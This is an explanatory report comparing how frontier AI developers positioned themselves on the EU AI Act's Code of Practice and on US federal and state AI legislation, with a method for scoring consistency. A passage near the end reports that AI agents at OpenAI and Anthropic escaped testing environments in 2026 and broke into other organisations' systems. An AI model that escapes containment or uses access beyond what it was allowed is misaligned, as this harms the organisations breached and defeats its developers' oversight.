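# Consistency of frontier AI developers' positions across the EU and US, 2025

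## The rules under debate in Brussels, Washington and the states in 2025

General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. The best-known ones come from a few American companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Llama and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok, while Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and also sell access to other firms' models through their cloud services. In 2025 the European Union and the US government wanted very different things from these seven companies. The EU had already passed a binding law and was collecting signatures on a voluntary code that explained how to comply with it. The US government had no such law and invited the companies to say which burdens it should lift. Legislators in California and New York were writing their own laws, which the companies could support,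 oppose or ask Congress to override.

Each company therefore left a record in both Europe and the United States. The two records should be compared with care, because signing a code under a statute already in force is different from advising a president about a statute that hasn't been written.

### The AI Act and its Code

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few and sets strict requirements for those it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter, the one that mattered most to the seven companies, covers general-purpose models.

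Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, pass information to firms that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the leading American models had passed by 2025.

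These articles are brief, and the legislators left the detail to a code of practice. A duty to "assess and mitigate" risk, for example, could mean writing a ten-page memo or setting up a standing department. Independent experts began drafting the Code on 30 September 2024, with nearly a thousand participants from AI companies, universities, rights holders' groups and civil society. They released three drafts, the last on 11 March 2025, and missed the Act's deadline of 2 May by about ten weeks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final Code on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began on 2 August.

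The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters help providers meet their duties under Article 53 of the Act, while the Safety and Security chapter covers those under Article 55 and concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission promises will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. The Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool on 1 August (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

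From 2 August 2025, model providers had the same legal duties under the Act whether or not they signed the Code. However, the Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce those duties for another year, and it gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

### Who signed

According to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, about 26 companies were on the first list of signatories. The seven American developers split as follows.

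| Company | Decision on the Code | Date of announcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | 11 July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | 21 July 2025 |
| Google | Signed in full | 30 July 2025 |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | On the Commission's list of 1 August 2025; its president had called signing "likely" on 18 July |
| Amazon | Signed in full | On the Commission's list of 1 August 2025 |
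| xAI | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | 31 July 2025 |
| Meta | Did not sign | 18 July 2025 |

The list has since shrunk. The version the European Commission had online on 9 September 2026 contains 21 full signatories and notes separately that xAI signed one chapter. All seven companies in the table had the same status then as on 1 August 2025, so the reduction came from other firms. Because xAI left out two chapters, it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and Meta has to do the same for all the duties the code covers.

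Signing carried political risk for American companies. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration criticised the Commission's move and accused it of forcing American companies to sign. The five companies that signed in full did so while their own government was attacking the document, in the same summer that they were seeking favourable policy from Washington.

### Washington asks which burdens to remove

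No federal statute specifically governed frontier models, the usual American term for the most capable general-purpose models. General law, including copyright, consumer protection and export controls, still applied to their developers. In October 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

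Three days later, on 23 January 2025, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. On 6 February the White House's science office asked the public what the plan should contain. Anyone could answer, on almost any subject. The request's stated purpose was to sustain American dominance in AI and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page that collects the answers.

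That wording limits how much anyone can infer from the replies, because a company asked to name burdens will do so. The experts in Europe had been asking how to make existing duties workable, so a company could answer both questions honestly and still produce two very different documents. But the invitation does not explain everything in the replies, since it did not require companies to ask for any particular law or to leave out safety measures they were endorsing elsewhere.

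The comment period closed on 15 March. Shortly afterwards, the law firm Mintz published a bulletin titled *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*. The official collection now holds 10,068 responses, even after officials removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. Several large companies released their own submissions before the government did, and Mintz picked out their requests on export controls, energy supply, copyright and preemption (federal law overriding state law on the same subject). The White House (2025) released the full set of comments in April and published the finished Action Plan on 23 July.

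### The states, and the attempts to stop them

Developers had reason to seek federal preemption because states were advancing AI legislation while Congress was not. California's Senate Bill 1047, passed by the legislature in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people used them.

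Other bills kept coming, and one AI company that Mintz quotes put the number introduced in the states at 781 by March 2025. Many of them dealt with deepfakes, hiring software or chatbots for children rather than catastrophic risk, so the total is a poor guide to how many rules a frontier developer would have faced.

Republicans in the House of Representatives responded with the moratorium, which they placed in the large budget bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing their own laws on AI models and automated decision systems, with exceptions for laws that made AI easier to deploy. It offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, so a company could want a single national standard and still oppose ten years without one. Senate Republicans made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money, and a late compromise to shorten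 it to five years failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

With the moratorium gone, California enacted Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, and does not mandate a shutdown capability or an annual audit. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns, and took effect on 1 January 2026.

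New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version required large developers to publish a safety protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours and not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating amendments that brought the text close to SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline.

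The state laws and the Code's Safety and Security chapter both call for a written framework for severe risks, some disclosure about each model, and reports when something goes wrong. They differ in legal force and in detail, but they overlap enough that a company's views of the two can fairly be compared.

In November 2025 Republicans again sought support for language that would block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and again they failed to get it through Congress. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December (Federal Register, 2025) that directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband money to states that had them. The order did not itself strike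 down any state law. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would not override state laws on child safety or on states' own use of AI.

| Date | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU | The AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | California | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 30 September 2024 | EU | Work on the Code begins |
| 23 January 2025 | Washington | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
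| 6 February 2025 | Washington | The White House requests ideas for the Action Plan |
| 11 March 2025 | EU | The experts release the Code's third draft |
| 15 March 2025 | Washington | Comments on the Action Plan close |
| 22 May 2025 | Washington | The House passes the moratorium |
| June 2025 | New York | The legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 1 July 2025 | Washington | The Senate removes the moratorium, 99 to 1 |
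| 10 July 2025 | EU | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 23 July 2025 | Washington | The White House publishes the Action Plan |
| 1 August 2025 | EU | The Commission confirms the Code and lists the first signatories |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 29 September 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | Washington | Trump signs the order against state AI laws |
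| December 2025 | New York | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 2 June 2026 | Washington | Trump signs the order on voluntary access to models before release |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |

The Action Plan submissions were due four days after the third draft of the Code came out, and the two earlier drafts had been public for months, so the companies knew roughly what the EU would ask of them when they wrote to Washington. When they decided on the Code in July, they also knew that the moratorium had failed and that states could still pass their own laws. A company that changed its tone between March and July may have been responding to the moratorium's failure as much as to a European audience.

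### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The EU's one-year grace period ended on 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) traces these powers to Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. The Office can also have a model taken off the market.

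The EU delayed part of the AI Act through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Model providers' duties and the AI Office's powers stayed on the original schedule, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

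The AI Office has so far used those powers to request information. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including their number and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes that request and an open letter in which civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers call on the Commission to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

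Washington has sought early access to companies' models without passing a law. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence. It is hard to tell how voluntary the process feels to companies, since the White House does not plan to publish the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model, and said of the voluntary process: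 "But we of course did it." Axios' *EU tech chief*, which quoted him, also reported that the EU was working on its own scheme for testing models before release.

There is still no federal statute preempting state AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more six months after Trump's December order than before it. The pressure on states may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The same article reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, has argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules.

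The serious proposals in Congress now pair preemption with federal duties, unlike the moratorium. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their next version, the FRONTIER Act, went to House committees on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish risk frameworks, undergo yearly audits and report incidents, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas the bill covers.

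That clause was unclear from the start about how much state law it would displace. The word "new" suggests that existing laws would survive, but the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) described the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure. Trahan has since changed course. Her 19 November summary calls for a federal floor that would displace only state laws less protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress takes up the question in January 2027.

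## What a company commits to by signing the Code, and what refusing costs

A company that signs the Code commits to specific tasks, many with deadlines, on matters the AI Act covers in only a few lines. The Transparency and Copyright chapters mostly require it to keep records and limit what its software collects from the web. The Safety and Security chapter is far longer and affects whether the company may continue developing a model.

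### Transparency and copyright

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out three measures. A signatory has to document each model and keep the documents current, give regulators and downstream firms the parts that concern them, and keep the records accurate and secure. The Code supplies a standard form that covers the model's design and size, how the company trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. Regulators see their part only when they request it. Companies don't have to publish any of the form, though the chapter encourages them to consider publishing some of it.

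The Copyright chapter's single commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to write, update and carry out a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Five measures spell this out. The first requires the policy to be one document, with people inside the company responsible for it. The second bars a signatory's crawlers, the programs that collect pages from the web, from getting round paywalls or similar barriers, and requires them to skip sites that European courts or authorities have found to be persistent commercial infringers.

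The third measure requires the company's crawlers to obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, and to recognise other widely used machine-readable opt-outs. The fourth requires safeguards against model output that unlawfully copies protected works, and terms of use that forbid infringement. Finally, the company must give rights holders a contact point and a way to complain, and must handle their complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

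The Code's crawling rules cover only crawling that a company does or commissions, so they do not apply to a dataset bought from someone else. The copyright commitment also does not change copyright law, so a company could follow all five measures and still lose an infringement case. The Act separately requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content, whether or not it has signed the Code.

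### Safety and security

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains ten commitments. They are easiest to understand in roughly the order a company would meet them when preparing a new flagship model.

The company first needs a written framework for managing systemic risk. The framework must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier and describe the protections they would then need. It must have the framework in place at least two weeks before release, send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it, and reassess it at least once a year.

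The company must then assess the model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. For each risk, it tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk. This is the strongest promise in the Code, but the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, and a developer that sets its risk tiers high will seldom have to stop. The main check is that it must justify the tiers to the AI Office.

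A signatory must also involve an independent evaluator before releasing a model or explain why an exception applies. After release, it must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

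The company commits to specifying which kinds of attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders, and to protecting its model against them. These security commitments don't apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

The company puts all this in a model report, which it should normally give the AI Office by the day of release. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It includes the results of the relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each, and describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report every six months. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

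After an incident, the deadline for a company's first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
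| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

The remaining commitments cover record-keeping and who in the company is responsible for risk. Samwald and colleagues assign managing risk and monitoring it to different executives, so that a head of research does not check their own work. Parts of this commitment were still unclear long after companies had signed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is devoted to interpreting it.

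*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. Such passages don't establish full compliance, and a voluntary policy is easier to drop than a promise a regulator is monitoring. Still, for a company that already had a safety framework and published test results, signing added less to its existing practices than a list of ten commitments suggests.

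### Signing everything, one chapter or nothing

A provider of a model with systemic risk could sign the whole Code, as five of the seven companies did; sign only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did; or refuse to sign, as Meta did.

| | Whole Code | Safety and Security only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 | Articles 53 and 55 |
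| How to show compliance | Follow the Code | Follow the chapter for Article 55, and use other adequate means for transparency and copyright | Use other adequate means throughout, and explain how they satisfy the Act |
| What the Commission offers | Enforcement centred on adherence to the Code, and possible credit when it sets a fine | The same benefits, for systemic-risk duties only | Neither benefit, and possibly more requests for information and access |
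| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | The same |
| Start of duties | 2 August 2025 | The same | The same |
| Start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 | The same | The same |
| Deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | The same | The same |

Signatories and non-signatories differ only in how they prove compliance and how the regulator treats them. In its answers to questions about signing, the European Commission promises signatories "increased trust" in return for openness about their methods. It also said that if a company had not put every measure in place straight after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up. Signatories also have the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office that works on applying the Code consistently. A company that disliked parts of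 the text could therefore gain some say in its interpretation by signing.

Signing the Code does not guarantee a company safety from the regulator. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, and a company that signs without following the Code has even weaker evidence.

A company that refuses to sign has to find its own way to prove compliance. The European Commission expects it to report its measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. The Code therefore remains the benchmark even for companies that reject it. A company that refuses may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about its methods. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* advised providers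 to weigh this extra scrutiny against the Code's added commitments. The law firm treated signing as a choice about compliance costs, and many companies' lawyers presumably did the same.

A company that refuses to sign the Code stays free to argue about what the Act requires. For example, Article 55 has no 30-day limit on delaying an outside evaluator's findings, so a company that never accepted the limit can maintain that the Act doesn't require one. A company that leaves out one or two chapters keeps this freedom only in the areas those chapters cover, and loses the benefits of signing in those areas.

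Companies can sign the Code or withdraw from it at any time. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, and signatories will have to decide again whether to sign an updated version.

### Why the maximum fine is the same

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the rule for fines. For a provider whose worldwide turnover in the previous financial year was *T*, the ceiling is

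maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €3 billion for a provider with a turnover of €100 billion. For a provider with a turnover of €300 million, it is €15 million, because 3% would be only €9 million. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, which the largest companies compared here far exceed.

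The maximum fine is the same whether or not a company signs the Code, because the Article covers providers and every company compared here is one. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, gives it false or incomplete information, ignores an order to take corrective measures, or withholds access to a model. Refusing to sign is not grounds for a fine, and breaking a promise in the Code leads to one only if the company has also broken the Act.

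The Commission next decides how far below the ceiling to set the fine, and it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, describes adherence as a possible mitigating factor. If, for example, the Commission thought €1 billion the right fine for our €100 billion company and then took off a tenth because it had followed the Code, signing would have saved €100 million. Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a rate for the reduction, so the actual saving could be zero. If a company that refuses to sign receives more requests for information, it also has more chances to answer one badly, which is itself grounds for a fine.

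The AI Office can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, whether or not the provider signed the Code. For a large company, losing access to that market could cost more than the fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the evaluations the Office can commission may include access to source code.

The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the count, up to a limit of ten years.

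### What a signature is evidence of

A company has good reason to sign the Code even if it thinks the AI Act is a mistake. Its duties and the maximum fine are the same whether or not it signs, and the regulator has said it will trust the Code as a way to comply. Google signed while publishing objections to both the Act and the Code. A signature therefore shows that a company preferred the Code to other ways of complying, but it is weak evidence that the company supports the law.

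Signing the Code is only weak evidence that a company supports the Act, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 95% of developers who support the Act would sign, and that 75% of those who oppose it would also sign to have an easier relationship with the regulator. An observer who initially thought a company equally likely to support or oppose the Act should raise the probability of support from 50% to about 56% if the company signs, and lower it to about 17% if it refuses. Refusal is more informative because so few supporters would refuse. Other figures would give other results, but a signature can't be strong evidence of support whenever most opponents have reason to sign. Refusal doesn't prove opposition either, since a company may accept the law but object to how the Code interprets it.

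A serious counterargument is that a company hostile to regulation would be unlikely to volunteer for the scrutiny that comes with signing the Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. A company that signs it accepts specific commitments, including a five-day deadline and outside access to a version of its model with few safeguards, and the AI Office can check its conduct against a published text.

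Signing the Code does expose a company, but not enough to support the argument. Many of the measures depend on what is "appropriate", companies set their own risk tiers, and they can leave the Code at any time. The Commission also expects to send more requests for information to companies that refuse to sign. If that happens, signing will spare a company some of those requests, though it will also make the company's promises easier to check.

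In 2026 the European Commission said that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI published an account in July of how its practices matched the Code. Both statements deserve some caution, because OpenAI was describing its own conduct and the Commission was relying largely on what companies had told it. The open letter that Uuk describes complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

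That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, got out of testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's gained access to three organisations. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. His complaint doesn't establish that OpenAI missed the Code's five-day deadline for reporting to the AI Office, because those reports are confidential and Benifei sits in the Parliament, not the Office.

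The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, all subjects of the Safety and Security chapter. It had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The Commission replied that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), which also relays the Bloomberg report.

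Signing did not protect the two companies from scrutiny. The break-ins would have drawn a regulator's attention to any provider, so the scrutiny is not evidence that signing attracted it.

The dispute over these cases also shows where a signature might count for more. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Stanciuc notes that the Act exempts research. The Code is more explicit. Its signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed that text, so they would find it awkward to argue that testing was outside the AI Office's authority. They could still argue this, and if a court agreed that the Act did not apply, the Commission could not fine them for breaking the Code alone.

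All five large American signatories stayed after enforcement began, so they evidently found the commitments bearable or thought leaving would look worse. Their decision to stay is a little more informative than their original signatures, which came a year before anyone could be fined.

A company's signature is most informative about its view of particular practices. By signing the safety chapter, the company accepts that it can assess severe risks before release, open its models to outside evaluators and report a cyberattack within five days. It would then have difficulty telling an American legislature that these practices are unworkable without contradicting itself. It could still consistently argue that a state government is the wrong body to require them.

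## How to compare positions taken under different laws

Signing the Code and advising the White House are such different acts that comparing the two documents directly shows little about a company's consistency. A fair comparison requires finding the points where the company addressed the same rule in both places, then checking whether the law explains any difference in its positions.

### From documents to comparable positions

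A good comparison starts with dated, first-hand evidence, such as a signature, a consultation response, a letter about a bill or a court filing, and includes the date, recipient and exact wording of each item. Press summaries help in finding these documents, but they tend to drop conditions. This matters because a company that supports federal rules "provided they are voluntary" has not supported a legal duty.

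The next step is to separate what the rule would require, who would make it, whether it would be binding, and how the company argues for its view. Just Security, a law and policy site, compared several Action Plan submissions from March 2025, which mix all four. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, which concerns who makes the rules. It also opposed mandatory disclosures that could reveal trade secrets, which concerns what the rules require. OpenAI proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the government, so its main point was that the arrangement should not be binding. OpenAI also called fair use for AI a "matter of national security", which is an argument for its view.

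The argument needs an entry separate from the position because companies naturally choose reasons that will appeal to the listener. A position or argument is audience-dependent if it changes with the listener while the rule and the circumstances stay the same. Reversing a position for a different audience is much more serious than defending the same position with a different argument, which is a mild form of audience-dependence.

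The next step is to keep only matched questions, on which a company took a position in both the EU and the US. This excludes export controls and power supply, which take up much of the American submissions but which the companies had no reason to discuss with the Code's drafters. Each pair of positions then falls into one of four classes.

| Result | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The company took the same position in both places |
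| Difference explained by the law in force | The positions differ, and a specific legal provision accounts for it |
| Conflict | The positions differ, and no legal provision accounts for it |
| No evidence | The company took no recorded position in at least one place |

Most disputes will be about whether the law explains a difference. One should be able to name the provision and show how the company's position follows from it. It isn't enough that Europe has a statute and America does not, because that would excuse almost any difference. A company that honours opt-outs in Europe, where copyright law recognises them, and relies on fair use in the United States passes this test. Its position is jurisdiction-dependent, meaning that it changes because the law already in force differs.

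Differences in law do not excuse contradictory claims of fact, such as calling a test impossible in one place and promising it in another. But a company can sincerely object that a test is a waste of money and still pay for it where the law leaves little choice.

### The six matched questions

Six questions came up on both sides of the Atlantic and affect frontier developers directly.

| Question | European side | American side |
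|---|---|---|
| Should the law require a safety framework? | Article 55 and the Code's Safety and Security chapter | SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal proposals |
| Should developers have to disclose information about their models? | Article 53, the Code's documentation form and model reports | SB 53's published reports and proposed disclosure rules |
| Should outsiders or the government test models? | The Code's independent evaluators and the AI Office's evaluations | Federal testing and the outside audits in some bills |
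| Should the law limit training on copyrighted works? | Opt-outs and the Copyright chapter | The scope of fair use |
| Should developers face penalties or liability? | Fines under the AI Act | Penalties in state bills and liability for harm |
| Should one rule-maker govern the whole market? | The EU over its member states | The federal government over the states |

These headings are broad, so two positions under the same heading may not be comparable. On disclosure, for example, most of the Code's paperwork goes to regulators, while SB 53 requires publication. Google warned, Just Security reports, that forced transparency "could provide a roadmap" for malicious actors. That is a reason to object to publishing technical details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator who keeps them confidential. A fair comparison is between positions on the same kind of disclosure, whether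 publication or confidential reporting.

Anthropic asked the US government to keep the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and to give it a firmer legal basis for testing models. A company can want a capable government tester without wanting to be required to submit every model to it. Penalties for a developer's own breach, which the AI Act imposes, also differ from liability for what its customers do. Google argued in its submission that firms deploying a model should be liable for misuse in their own applications, but this doesn't show whether it supports fines on developers that break a safety rule.

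On five of the six questions, support means accepting some obligation or limit on developers. Support for having one rule-maker only means wanting a single authority, which could write strict rules or hardly any. Adding up all six answers therefore wouldn't measure how much regulation a company wants.

### Scoring an invented company

Each company receives two scores per question, one for the EU and one for the US. A score of +1 means support, −1 means opposition, and 0 means that the company addressed the question but the evidence does not establish support or opposition. The cell is blank if the company did not address the question.

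If *E* is the European score, *A* the American score and *n* the number of questions with both, then

average gap = (1/*n*) × the sum of |*E* − *A*|.

The result runs from 0, for identical positions throughout, to 2, for opposite positions throughout.

Dunmore, an invented developer, signed the whole Code in July 2025. It told the White House that safety frameworks should remain voluntary, but endorsed a state bill requiring public reports on models. It also asked the federal government to confirm that existing fair-use doctrine covers AI training. The signature is the only evidence of Dunmore's European position on these three subjects.

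Dunmore wrote to the Code's drafters that independent evaluation before release was practical and should stay in the text. It then told a state legislature that the same practice was unworkable. It opposed fines in a state bill but never mentioned them in Europe. It asked both Brussels and Washington for a single set of rules across the market.

| Question | US score | EU score, signature as support | Result | EU score, signature as neutral | Result |
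|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | −1 | +1 | Conflict | 0 | Explained by law |
| Disclosure | +1 | +1 | Agreement | 0 | Explained by law |
| Outside testing | −1 | +1 | Conflict | +1 | Conflict |
| Copyright | −1 | +1 | Explained by law | 0 | Explained by law |
| Penalties | −1 | blank | No evidence | blank | No evidence |
| One rule-maker | +1 | +1 | Agreement | +1 | Agreement |

If the signature counts as support, the gaps on the five scored pairs are 2, 0, 2, 2 and 0, averaging 1.2. If it counts as neutral, the gaps are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 0, averaging 1.0.

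The average barely changes between the two readings, but the classes change a good deal. The first reading counts signatures as support, which gives Dunmore two conflicts and also credits it with an agreement where its American position matches. The second scores those signatures as zero, which removes that agreement and one of the conflicts. The pairs scored zero are classed as "explained by law" because the AI Act already bound Dunmore, so its signature revealed no clear preference. The conflict over testing remains on both readings because Dunmore stated its view in words in both the EU and the US. Anyone using the average should therefore publish the classes and the number of scored pairs with it.

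Neutral is the better default because a signature is weak evidence of support. Where a company published its reasons for signing or refusing, those reasons should replace the default. A neutral score covers only whether the company supports the rule, and the signature still counts against any claim that the practice is impossible. This answers the objection that the default is too lenient on signatories because signing was the most important thing most of them did in Europe.

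### How existing scorecards and studies measure positions

Published scorecards mostly measure how far a company supports regulation, not how consistent its positions are. The scorecard closest to this subject is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, one of which tracks their involvement in AI safety legislation. The institute's staff compile what each company did about the AI Act, several state bills and preemption, and outside experts then assign the grades.

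The index's experts give one letter grade for a whole group of indicators and choose the weights themselves. The lobbying record therefore shares a grade with nine other indicators, including whether the company signed the Code. The best grade goes to companies that advocate stronger safety standards, and the worst to those that undermine regulation. A company that opposed every rule everywhere would get a bad grade despite being consistent. One that praised regulation in Brussels and fought it in Sacramento could get the same middling grade as a company with lukewarm views everywhere. The index also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

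Climate researchers have a more developed system. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes a database that covered about 600 companies and 300 industry groups in September 2024. Analysts score each piece of evidence from +2 for strong support to −2 for opposition, record its date and region, and sort it by policy subject and source type. They give more weight to consultation responses, statements by top management and recent evidence. Each company receives a score from 0 to 100 and a separate score for its trade associations' positions.

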